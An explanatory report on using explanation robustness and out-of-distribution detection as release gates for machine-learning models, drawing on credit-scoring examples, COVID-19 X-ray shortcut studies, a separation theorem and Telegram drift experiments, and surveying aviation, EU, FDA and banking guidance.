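# Explanation Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Detection as Release Gates for AI Models

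## What is a release gate, and what do these two checks measure?

A release gate is a test with a fixed pass mark that a machine-learning model must meet before it goes into use. The best-known measurement is accuracy. To measure it, the team holds back part of its data, runs the finished model on that part, and counts the right answers. Researchers and safety engineers have proposed two further measurements for the same role, neither of which shows how often the model is right. Explanation stability, also called explanation robustness, is how little the explanation for an output changes when the input changes slightly. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data.

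### The gate as a decision rule

A gate is a short decision rule. The team measures something about the candidate model, compares the result with a pass mark, and releases the model, blocks it or refers the case to a person. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for a company's marketing assistant, which runs on a large language model (LLM). The gate runs each new build through a bank of test questions and promotes it only if it passes at least 95% of the safety tests, cites sources in at least 80% of the cases that call for them, and meets three similar pass marks. A build that falls below 70% of any target (for example, under 56% for citations) fails outright, and builds that miss by less go to the engineers. Over 38 test runs, two builds failed outright.

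Being able to refer a case matters because the measurement is only a sample. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a system that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials against a pass mark of 85%. The observed rate is 90%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The same rate over 200 trials would be a pass. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) adds a "not evaluable" outcome for cases that produced no measurements, and missing evidence can never lead to promotion. A consulting firm uses this system on LLM tools that answer from a client's documents.

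A gate can err by clearing a bad model or by blocking a good one. The usual convention, that every test must pass, guards only against clearing a bad one, as Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, points out. Suppose each test wrongly passes a flawed model 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time, and suppose the tests err independently. A gate that demands 20 passes out of 20 then blocks 64% of the good models. A gate that demands only 15 keeps practically all of them, and even in a pool with a hundred flawed models for every good one, 99.6% of what it clears is good. (Real tests tend to err together, which makes the trade much worse.)

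Counting passes in this way makes sense only when all the tests are imperfect measures of the same requirement. Pollanen puts requirements that are each mandatory into separate checks. Explanation stability and OOD detection would also need separate checks, if a team wants them at all, because a stable explanation doesn't help an applicant who is unlike anyone in the training data.

### When the explanation changes and the decision does not

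A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants on three features: monthly income, the share of income that goes to debt payments, and the number of late payments in the past two years. The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. A reference applicant with an income of $4,000, a debt share of 30% and no late payments gets 80 points. The model subtracts 1 point for every $200 of income below $4,000, 10 points for each late payment, and a flat 25 points if the debt share exceeds 40%.

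Now an applicant with an income of $3,200, a debt share of 40.5% and two late payments scores 31, and the lender refuses. An attribution explains one output by giving each input feature a number for its share in that output. Here the numbers are −4 for income, −25 for debt and −20 for late payments. They add up to −49, the gap between this applicant's score and the reference score. Most attribution methods aim for a sum of this kind, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026).

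A perturbation is a small deliberate change to an input, made to see what else changes. Lower the debt share by one percentage point:

| Debt share | Income | Debt | Late payments | Score | Decision | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | −4 | −25 | −20 | 31 | refuse | debt |
| 39.5% | −4 | 0 | −20 | 56 | refuse | late payments |

The applicant gets a refusal either way, but for a different main reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that creditors in the United States are legally required to state the "principal reasons" when they turn someone down. Under the procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the group of features with the largest share becomes the leading candidate for the notice. An applicant acting on the notice would pay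 down debt in the first case but wait for the late payments to drop off the record in the second.

With a model this simple, anyone can read the shares off the formula. For a neural network or a few hundred decision trees nobody can, and the shares have to come from a method. Three kinds recur in the literature:

- SHAP starts from a reference input, switches the features one by one to the applicant's values, and averages the change that each feature brings over all possible orders of switching.
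- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula in which the copies nearest the original count most.
- Gradient attributions use the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score would move if that feature moved by a tiny amount.

On the loan model, SHAP reproduces the table, but a gradient attribution leaves debt out of the reasons. The score is flat on both sides of the 40% step, so the slope for debt is zero at both 40.5% and 39.5%. Sarpong and Commey list this as a general weakness of raw gradients: where the model is locally flat, a feature can get a number near zero even if it can move the output a great deal. LIME's result would be somewhere in between, because some of its altered copies fall on each side of the step, and the weight it gives to debt depends on how widely it scatters them.

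The gradient explanation is perfectly stable under this perturbation but leaves out the biggest reason for the first refusal. The SHAP explanation is unstable but right both times. A gate on stability alone would therefore pass the gradient explanation and fail the SHAP one. The gradient explanation lacks faithfulness, also called fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes.

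Faithfulness is harder to specify than that definition suggests. A slope of zero correctly describes how slightly more debt would affect the score, but it is the wrong answer to why the lender refused this person. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. SHAP's numbers also depend on the reference. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two features that both equal 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets half the credit, and with (1, 0) the second feature gets all of it.

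Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. If two features carry the same information, a retrained model relies on one or the other largely by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking that always puts the same feature first across these models is wrong half the time.

A team that writes a stability gate also has to state what may vary and what must stay the same. In the loan example, the order of the reasons changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), by contrast, reports that grouping numerical features into bins changed the sizes of SHAP and LIME attributions but hardly changed the order of the features. For one version of SHAP, the sizes shifted by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise. The change can also be in the model's training rather than its input. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares feature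 rankings across 100 credit models that differ only in the random seed used for training.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection deals with inputs that are unusual for the model, unlike the perturbed loan application, which was still an ordinary one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines new data as in-distribution when inputs and correct answers occur together with the same probabilities as in training, P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) = P<sub>new</sub>(X, Y), and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Only samples from the true distribution are available, so every detector works with an estimate of it.

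A standard image classifier returns one of the labels on its list whatever the image shows, so an unfamiliar input does not produce an error message. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that models often attach high confidence to the wrong label.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of data drift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for a given input stays the same. In semantic shift, the content changes, typically because a new category appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples from driving. Night scenes contain familiar categories that look different, while a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system whose training data had none. The paper treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an input can move along both, as an unknown vehicle in the dark would. The distinction comes from image recognition and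 fits loan files less neatly. If a small firm applies on a form meant for households, the content is new, but the possible outcomes are still repayment and default.

The two shifts can call for different responses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) contrast a blurred road sign with a type of sign the system has never seen. One of the model's labels is still correct for the blurred sign, and a good model may choose it. None of the labels is correct for the new sign, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), most detection research has tried to detect new categories, though some recent work tries instead to detect any input on which the model fails.

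An unfamiliar input can also mean one outside the training data or one outside the conditions the system was designed for. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) includes OOD detection among five properties to assess, and defines it as flagging inputs outside the system's operational domain. Engineers write that domain down as the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work, which need not match the training data. Hodge and colleagues observe that a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a sign reader meant for European roads. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside the ODD but may still be unfamiliar to the model, and a detector that checked only the written conditions would not flag it.

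### What a team can test before release

A team can measure explanation stability fully before release, using data it already has. The hypothetical lender could take 1,000 past refusals, shift each debt share by one percentage point, count how often the top reason stays the same, and compare the result with a pass mark of, say, 95%. The team then needs to repeat the check only if someone changes the model or the explanation method.

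OOD detection happens after release, because the inputs that matter do not arrive until the model is in use. The detector runs alongside the model, scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses an alarm threshold. An alarm must lead to a response, such as a request for a human operator to step in or a switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance, both of which Hodge and colleagues mention. A release gate can test the detector, its alarm threshold and the fallback in advance.

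The alarm threshold is different from the pass mark. The lender applies the alarm threshold to every application, but applies the pass mark only once, before release, to the detector as a whole. The pass mark might require the detector, at the chosen alarm threshold, to flag at least 90% of the unfamiliar files in a test set and no more than 5% of the familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues ask for requirements in this form, with a stated rate of false alarms at a stated rate of detection, because developers cannot build to a request for "a robust OOD detector". They also suggest that the frequency and accuracy of OOD detection can be used to judge whether a system is ready for release.

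The fallback needs its own test. If the lender receives 2,000 applications a day and the detector flags 5% of the familiar ones, loan officers get about 100 extra files daily, not counting any unfamiliar ones. If they can read only 40, the rest pile up, or somebody starts approving them without review, and then the detector protects nobody, even if it scored well. A car can't wait for a person to review the case, so its fallback, perhaps slowing to a stop, has to work within moments and in traffic.

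The unfamiliar files in the test set are also only the ones the team thought to collect. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends pairing benchmark scores with monitoring after deployment, because sensors, populations and language all change. It also recommends that developers disclose in advance which data changes would trigger a new evaluation.

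## Why test more than accuracy before release?

In 2020, several research groups published neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

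X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. In the replication, 408 positive images came from an online collection, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources separated positive from negative perfectly, so a network could score well just by telling the sources apart. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal a shortcut like this, because the held-back images come from the same two sources.

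*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.992 on held-back images from the original sources but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, so its margin over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. When the two datasets swapped roles, the figures were 0.995 and 0.70. Nine other network designs showed the same kind of gap.

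To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which are attributions overlaid on the image. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted the image corners and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped those letters between a positive and a negative image. The estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half, a larger increase than from almost any of 1,000 random patch swaps.

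### Which test would have caught it?

Testing accuracy at another hospital exposed this failure, but such a test can miss shortcuts that also work on the new data. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among the men than the women, and the networks could learn to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. Part of the remaining 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too, so DeGrave and colleagues consider testing on outside data insufficient and call explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

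Their evidence supports examining explanations, but it doesn't specifically support a stability gate. They checked where the attributions fell across many images, whereas earlier groups had each published one to three saliency maps and noted no shortcut. A network that always relies on the letter in the corner could have a perfectly stable explanation. An OOD detector might have flagged the Spanish images as unfamiliar, which would have warned the new hospital but would not have revealed the shortcut.

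Better data raised the AUROC on outside images from 0.70 to 0.80. For this data, the researchers took positive and negative cases from the same hospitals over the same period, and they used about a twentieth as many training images. Cropping out the edges of the images, including the letters there, made no difference, probably because the networks could still use many other shortcuts.

It is unclear whether any of these models were used in patient care. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the work took place, reported that several hospitals had received one of the published models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

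Newer X-ray models have similar problems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal X-rays, then ran four existing models on the edited images. In all four, the added disease also changed the scores for other diseases. Some of those changes may be correct, because the generator often added an enlarged heart when it wasn't prompted to.

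In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. With a simple classifier added, it reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91, but it showed signs of relying on chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on them detects patients who have already been diagnosed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Their own evidence is weaker, partly because some labels were wrong. Of five X-rays they inspected, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

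Models can fail for reasons other than bad data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained models for images, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on held-back data but differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behavior. The training data did not contain enough information to favor one model over another, which they call underspecification. They recommend explicit tests for whatever behavior the application requires.

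*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) holds that diagnosing underspecification is "not a pass-or-fail test", because all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, so using it as a release gate calls for caution. A good result on shifted data can also be an accident.

### The separation theorem

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that there is no limit to how differently two models can behave after release, even if they agree on every test of their predictions.

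Suppose the hypothetical lender plans to launch a mobile app, and its application form already has a field that will be 1 for app users. Nobody has used the app yet, so the field is 0 in all the test data. One model ignores the field, and another is identical except that it subtracts 30 points when the field is 1. Every test on past applications gives the same result for both models. But if the lender releases the second model, an app user who would have scored 80 under the first will score 50 and be refused once the app launches.

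The proof follows the same lines:

1. Take a reliable model *f* and a feature *v* that is 0 for every input in the test distribution. The model *f* gives *v* no weight.
2. Build a flawed model *f′* by adding *W* × *v* to the score, where *W* is any number. On the test distribution this adds *W* × 0 = 0, so the two models give identical outputs.
3. Any measurement that uses only the test inputs, the right answers and the outputs now has the same data to work with for both models, so it must return the same value. This covers accuracy, calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and every other score of that type.
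4. The slopes of the two models differ, however. The slope for *v* is 0 in *f* and *W* in *f′*. To compare them, list the average size of each feature's slope and take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a linear model, if the other slopes have a combined length *L* (the root of the sum of their squares), the similarity is *L*/√(*L*² + *W*²). With *L* = 3 and *W* = 4 it is 0.6, and a larger *W* brings it as close to 0 as desired.
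5. After release, let *v* be 1 for some inputs. The scores from *f* stay put, while those from *f′* shift by *W*. A large enough *W* pushes all of these inputs to the same answer, and if the two possible answers are equally common, *f′* is right only half the time.

In a numerical check with *W* = 8, the two models had identical accuracy on the test data. Similarity to the reliable model fell from 1.00 to 0.19, and once the dormant feature became active, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. A second theorem covers features that are nearly constant in the test data. The models' results on the prediction tests then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the feature gets closer to constant.

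The paper calls the similarity in step 4 "fidelity", which is confusing because it measures how close a model is to a trusted reference. Fidelity usually means how faithfully an explanation describes the model it explains, and the slopes of *f′* describe *f′* entirely faithfully.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem does not show that flaws of this kind are common. Shakhovska and colleagues call their construction an "existence witness" and say it is not a claim about typical deployed models, though they think it resembles real cases, such as a sensor channel that stays silent under normal conditions. The retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues are better evidence that models with equal test scores can behave differently in ordinary practice.

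It also doesn't support a gate on explanation stability under small perturbations, because the flawed model gets a perfect stability score. The model is linear, so its slopes are the same at every input, and its gradient attribution stays the same however an application is perturbed.

SHAP also fails to reveal the flaw. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The dormant feature is always 0 in the test data, so its SHAP value is *W*(0 − 0) = 0, and the flawed and reliable models have identical SHAP explanations on that data. As long as the feature stays at 0, only comparing weights or gradients with a trusted reference reveals the flaw.

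In the proof, the trusted reference is *f*, which is reliable by construction. A team releasing its first model has no such reference. A team replacing an old model can use the old one, but will also see many differences that may be harmless. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In more than a third of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings differed greatly (a rank correlation below 0.5). Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, and the disagreement came mainly from comparing different types, such as decision trees with linear models.

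Replacing a model with another of the same type does not always preserve its explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks with different random starting weights often had markedly different attributions, even when they predicted the same class for the same input. A gate that required attributions similar to the old model's would block many such replacements without evidence that they were flawed. Whether a model passes could also depend on the explanation method. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations can help tell apart models with the same outputs, but finds that explanation methods often contradict each other.

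A tester can also find the flaw more simply, by making up inputs. They can set the app field to 1 and watch the score drop by 30 points, without an explanation method or access to the model's weights. The theorem excludes this approach because it defines prediction tests as using only inputs from the test distribution. Shakhovska and colleagues correctly conclude that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify a closed commercial model against this failure before release. But a customer who can send the model any input is not bound by those constraints. The difficulty is knowing what to try. An application form has a few dozen fields, but with free text or images the tester would have to guess which of countless possible changes matters.

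The theorem restricts OOD detection less. A detector that uses only inputs would flag the first application from the app, because no training file had a 1 in that field. It would flag the application whichever of the two models the lender had released. It therefore cannot identify the flawed model, but it can stop either one from deciding the case alone. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not cover monitors that work after release, since they observe the new inputs.

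### Conformal coverage and the Telegram experiment

Shakhovska and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, with conformal coverage as their main test of predictions. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The team first runs the trained model on a separate calibration sample and records the probability it gave each right answer. If that probability was at least 0.3 in 90% of cases, the system then outputs every answer with a probability of 0.3 or more for each new input. An input with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets one answer, and an input with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right answer.

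The 90% coverage holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that five models for chronic kidney disease had coverage between 80% and 98% on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a second database, all five fell below 30%. One of them, a logistic regression, gave exactly one answer for each patient in the second database and was right for 24%.

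For the main experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues collected 30,066 messages, dated January to June 2026, from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. They used a logistic regression on short strings of characters to predict from the text alone whether a message was in the third that readers forwarded most or the third they forwarded least. They trained the model on between 300 and 4,000 messages from January, tested it on messages from January through May, and averaged the results over six random seeds.

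Besides coverage, they measured "explanation drift", which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's overall attribution profile and a reference profile from January. This measure compares one trained model with another without perturbing any inputs, so it differs from the stability that the lender would test by shifting debt shares.

| Training messages | Test month | Coverage | Accuracy | Explanation drift |
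|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 0.95 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 2,400 | January | 0.93 | 84% | 0.18 |
| 300 | January | 0.91 | 72% | 0.33 |
| 2,400 | March | 0.87 | 72% | 0.18 |
| 2,400 | May | 0.82 | 65% | 0.18 |

With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 0.93 to 0.82 as the news changed. With less training data, explanation drift rose from 0.13 to 0.33 while coverage stayed above 0.90. The authors conclude that each test misses a failure that the other catches, and that a model should be trusted only under conditions where it passes both, which they call the competence envelope. The envelope contains 4 of the 25 combinations of month and training size when the pass marks are coverage of at least 0.88 and drift of at most 0.20, as they chose. Coverage fell similarly for four other types of model, and both patterns reappeared on 36,642 Reddit posts about climate.

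The fall in coverage is solid evidence that a test result from January is a poor guide to performance in May. The case for the explanation test is weaker. Explanation drift is 0.18 in every month because it depends only on the trained weights, which do not change after January, so its stability is not evidence about Telegram. The shortage of training data hardly changed coverage but lowered plain accuracy from 87% to 72% on messages from the same month.

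On Telegram, the prediction measurement alone explained 74.8% of the variation in the model's true error, and adding the explanation measurement raised this only to 75.5%. On Reddit, adding it raised the share from 57% to 67%.

The experiment also measured how unfamiliar the messages had become, which is relevant to the out-of-distribution detection gate. The authors trained a second classifier to distinguish each month's messages from January's and converted its success into a score, where 0 means it could not tell them apart. The score rose from 0.20 for January to 0.75 in March, then fell to 0.57 in May, while the forwarding model's accuracy kept getting worse. Evidently, the unfamiliarity of the inputs does not directly measure how often the model is wrong.

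Such warnings can still be useful. One risk score combines unfamiliarity, explanation drift and the model's own uncertainty. It can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so it can be used after release. When the system answered only the 70% of messages with the lowest risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit.

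## Do regulators, standards or companies require these checks?

Regulators ask for measures similar to both checks, but in aviation, medicine and credit they generally let the company that builds the model set the passing threshold. Aviation regulators make the most specific requests, but so far only in guidance and proposals. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk with a text that they do not enforce.

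### Aviation guidance on unfamiliar inputs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs and equipment. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). The paper consists largely of numbered objectives for "the applicant", the company seeking approval. EASA describes these as a first set and not yet as definitive guidance, but it may refer to them in individual certification projects while formal rules are pending.

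Nineteen of the objectives concern explainability, a heading that for EASA includes monitoring of inputs and outputs. These six are the most relevant:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet the needs of engineers, authorities and accident investigators |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
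| EXP-05 | Have the system monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Have the system monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Have the system monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanations for users are valid |

None of the nineteen has a fixed passing threshold. The applicant specifies the limits and then has to show that the system can monitor them.

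EXP-05 is the closest to OOD detection. Its two parts, range and distribution, call for different checks. Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and its ODD allows visibility between 2 and 10 kilometres. The system misses the runway on 1% of clear approaches and 10% of hazy ones. If the developers expected 5% of approaches to be hazy, the overall miss rate is 1.45%. In a month when half the approaches are hazy, it is 5.5%, although every input is within the permitted range. A range check tests one input at a time, so it would miss this shift, which shows up only over many flights. EASA gives this kind of drift as an example of what a manufacturer should look for in recorded flight data.

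A monitor that checks only the listed parameters might meet EXP-05 and still miss a smear on the lens if the list doesn't include smears. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats the question more broadly. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, and its main example is a neural network that spots other aircraft. It describes checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development as an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. The reasoning is the same as for conformal coverage. This report is not binding either, and a disclaimer warns companies not to base any expectations about certification on it.

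EASA also covers what happens after an alarm. Training for pilots or controllers should include procedures for handling the monitor's alarms (EXP-18), and users should learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act (EXP-19). EASA also asks for a record of the monitoring results (EXP-08). Testing the detector alone would therefore cover only part of what the agency wants.

Before this monitoring starts, the applicant has to show that the data and the tests cover the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) separates two properties that EASA asks for. Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. A dataset with a few flights in every combination of weather and daylight could be complete, but it would not be representative if half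 of its flights were at night and real operations are 90% daytime.

Complete coverage quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into boxes and assessing data density and model stability across them. With ten intervals per condition, three conditions produce 1,000 boxes and ten produce 10 billion, more than any flight-test programme could fill with data.

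Measuring representativeness is also at an early stage. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have demonstrated one method, but only on a single simple feature and with a single significance test, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. The paper describes the step from EASA's objectives to a usable engineering process as "only loosely defined". The objectives also do not specify how good an OOD detector has to be.

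### Aviation guidance on explanations

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators from explanations for the people who use the system. The first kind should help clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behavior. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps in this way on the COVID-19 networks. For image systems, the Concept Paper refers to the methods in the report by Cima and colleagues, including saliency maps and local approximations, the family that includes LIME. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research.

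EASA proposes five attributes that would make explanations for users measurable: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Validity might include stability, which isn't listed separately, but the Concept Paper doesn't define validity. The objective for validity, EXP-17, is a single sentence saying that the applicant should ensure the validity of the explanation for each output relevant to the task. It has no "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's term for a way an applicant might show that it has met an objective, although the objectives for the other four attributes each have one.

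This gap lets companies interpret the objective in conflicting ways. In the loan example, a company that took "valid" to mean stable would choose the gradient explanation, while one that took it to mean faithful would choose SHAP. Faithfulness is closer to the ordinary meaning of "valid", but EASA doesn't specify a measure for it either.

How much explanation a user needs depends on the user's role. A system that only improves the display of nearby traffic (Level 1A) needs no explanations beyond those that existing cockpit rules require, while one that suggests a diversion airport (Level 1B) does. A fully autonomous system has no user who needs an explanation. EASA also accepts that explanations may have to wait until after the event, because reading one doesn't help a pilot in a time-critical situation. Explanations for engineers and authorities apply at every level, so a stability gate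 would apply more widely to them than to explanations for pilots.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across most industries and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* traces its idea of trustworthy AI to guidelines by an expert group.

The guidelines, as that 2026 paper explains, list seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety" and, separately, "transparency". The Act also treats these separately. It requires robust systems and interpretable outputs, but neither requirement directly covers the robustness of explanations.

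Three articles matter most here:

- Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain that output.
- Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and notice anomalies and unexpected performance.
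- Under Article 15, the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

None of the three mentions explanation stability or OOD detection, and none contains a number. The closest match to OOD detection is in recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, which is not binding by itself. It gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system operating outside predetermined boundaries. A provider could use an OOD detector to meet Article 15, but could also rely on backup systems or tests under many conditions.

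Article 9 of the Act requires something very like a release gate. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that were set in advance and suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds, so the hypothetical lender could define a gate on accuracy alone. An authority that also wanted a stability gate would have to argue that accuracy was not enough for the system's purpose.

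These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that the European Commission (2025) proposed, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

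Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Other standards do not create this presumption, even if they come from a European standards body, as ETSI's technical specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) does. Companies may still follow that specification voluntarily or write it into a contract.

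### Aviation rules in preparation

Articles 13 to 15 apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. EASA began that work with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. According to its list of consultations, EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026.

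Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA's proposal covers both robustness and explainability. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* says the proposal also includes requirements for operational explainability, EASA's term for explanations that users receive. The specifications are general, and EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect them to existing aviation regulations.

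EASA planned that second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It had still not appeared in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first, so the specifications were still a draft.

EASA is also revising its guidance. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. Without a pilot on board to respond to an alarm, a detector would need an automatic fallback or a remote operator, and the release test would have to include whichever one the applicant chose.

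### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold, so manufacturers have to take its guidance seriously even though it is not legally binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results for relevant groups of patients, and planning how to monitor performance after release, since patients and equipment change. An OOD detector can support that monitoring, but a manufacturer can follow the recommendation without one by comparing the device's outputs with later diagnoses.

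The FDA's rules for model updates come closest to a release gate. A manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. In final guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan state acceptance criteria. If a retrained model does not meet them, the manufacturer should not release that update under the plan.

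The manufacturer proposes the criteria, and the FDA reviews them as part of the plan. For example, a company selling chest X-ray software could promise that every retrained version will keep its accuracy at three outside hospitals and flag at least 90% of images from unsupported machines. The second promise would be a release gate on OOD detection. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the company could not drop that gate and still rely on the authorisation. The guidance does not require such a criterion or set a value for it.

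### Bank models and refused loans

For fifteen years, the standard US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011. It advised banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's outputs, and to test the model over a wide range of inputs to find where it stops working well. These checks resemble explanation stability tests and OOD detection, respectively, but the first measures changes in the model's output rather than in its explanation.

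The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, model risk management should be proportionate to a bank's size, complexity and risks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said that the guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

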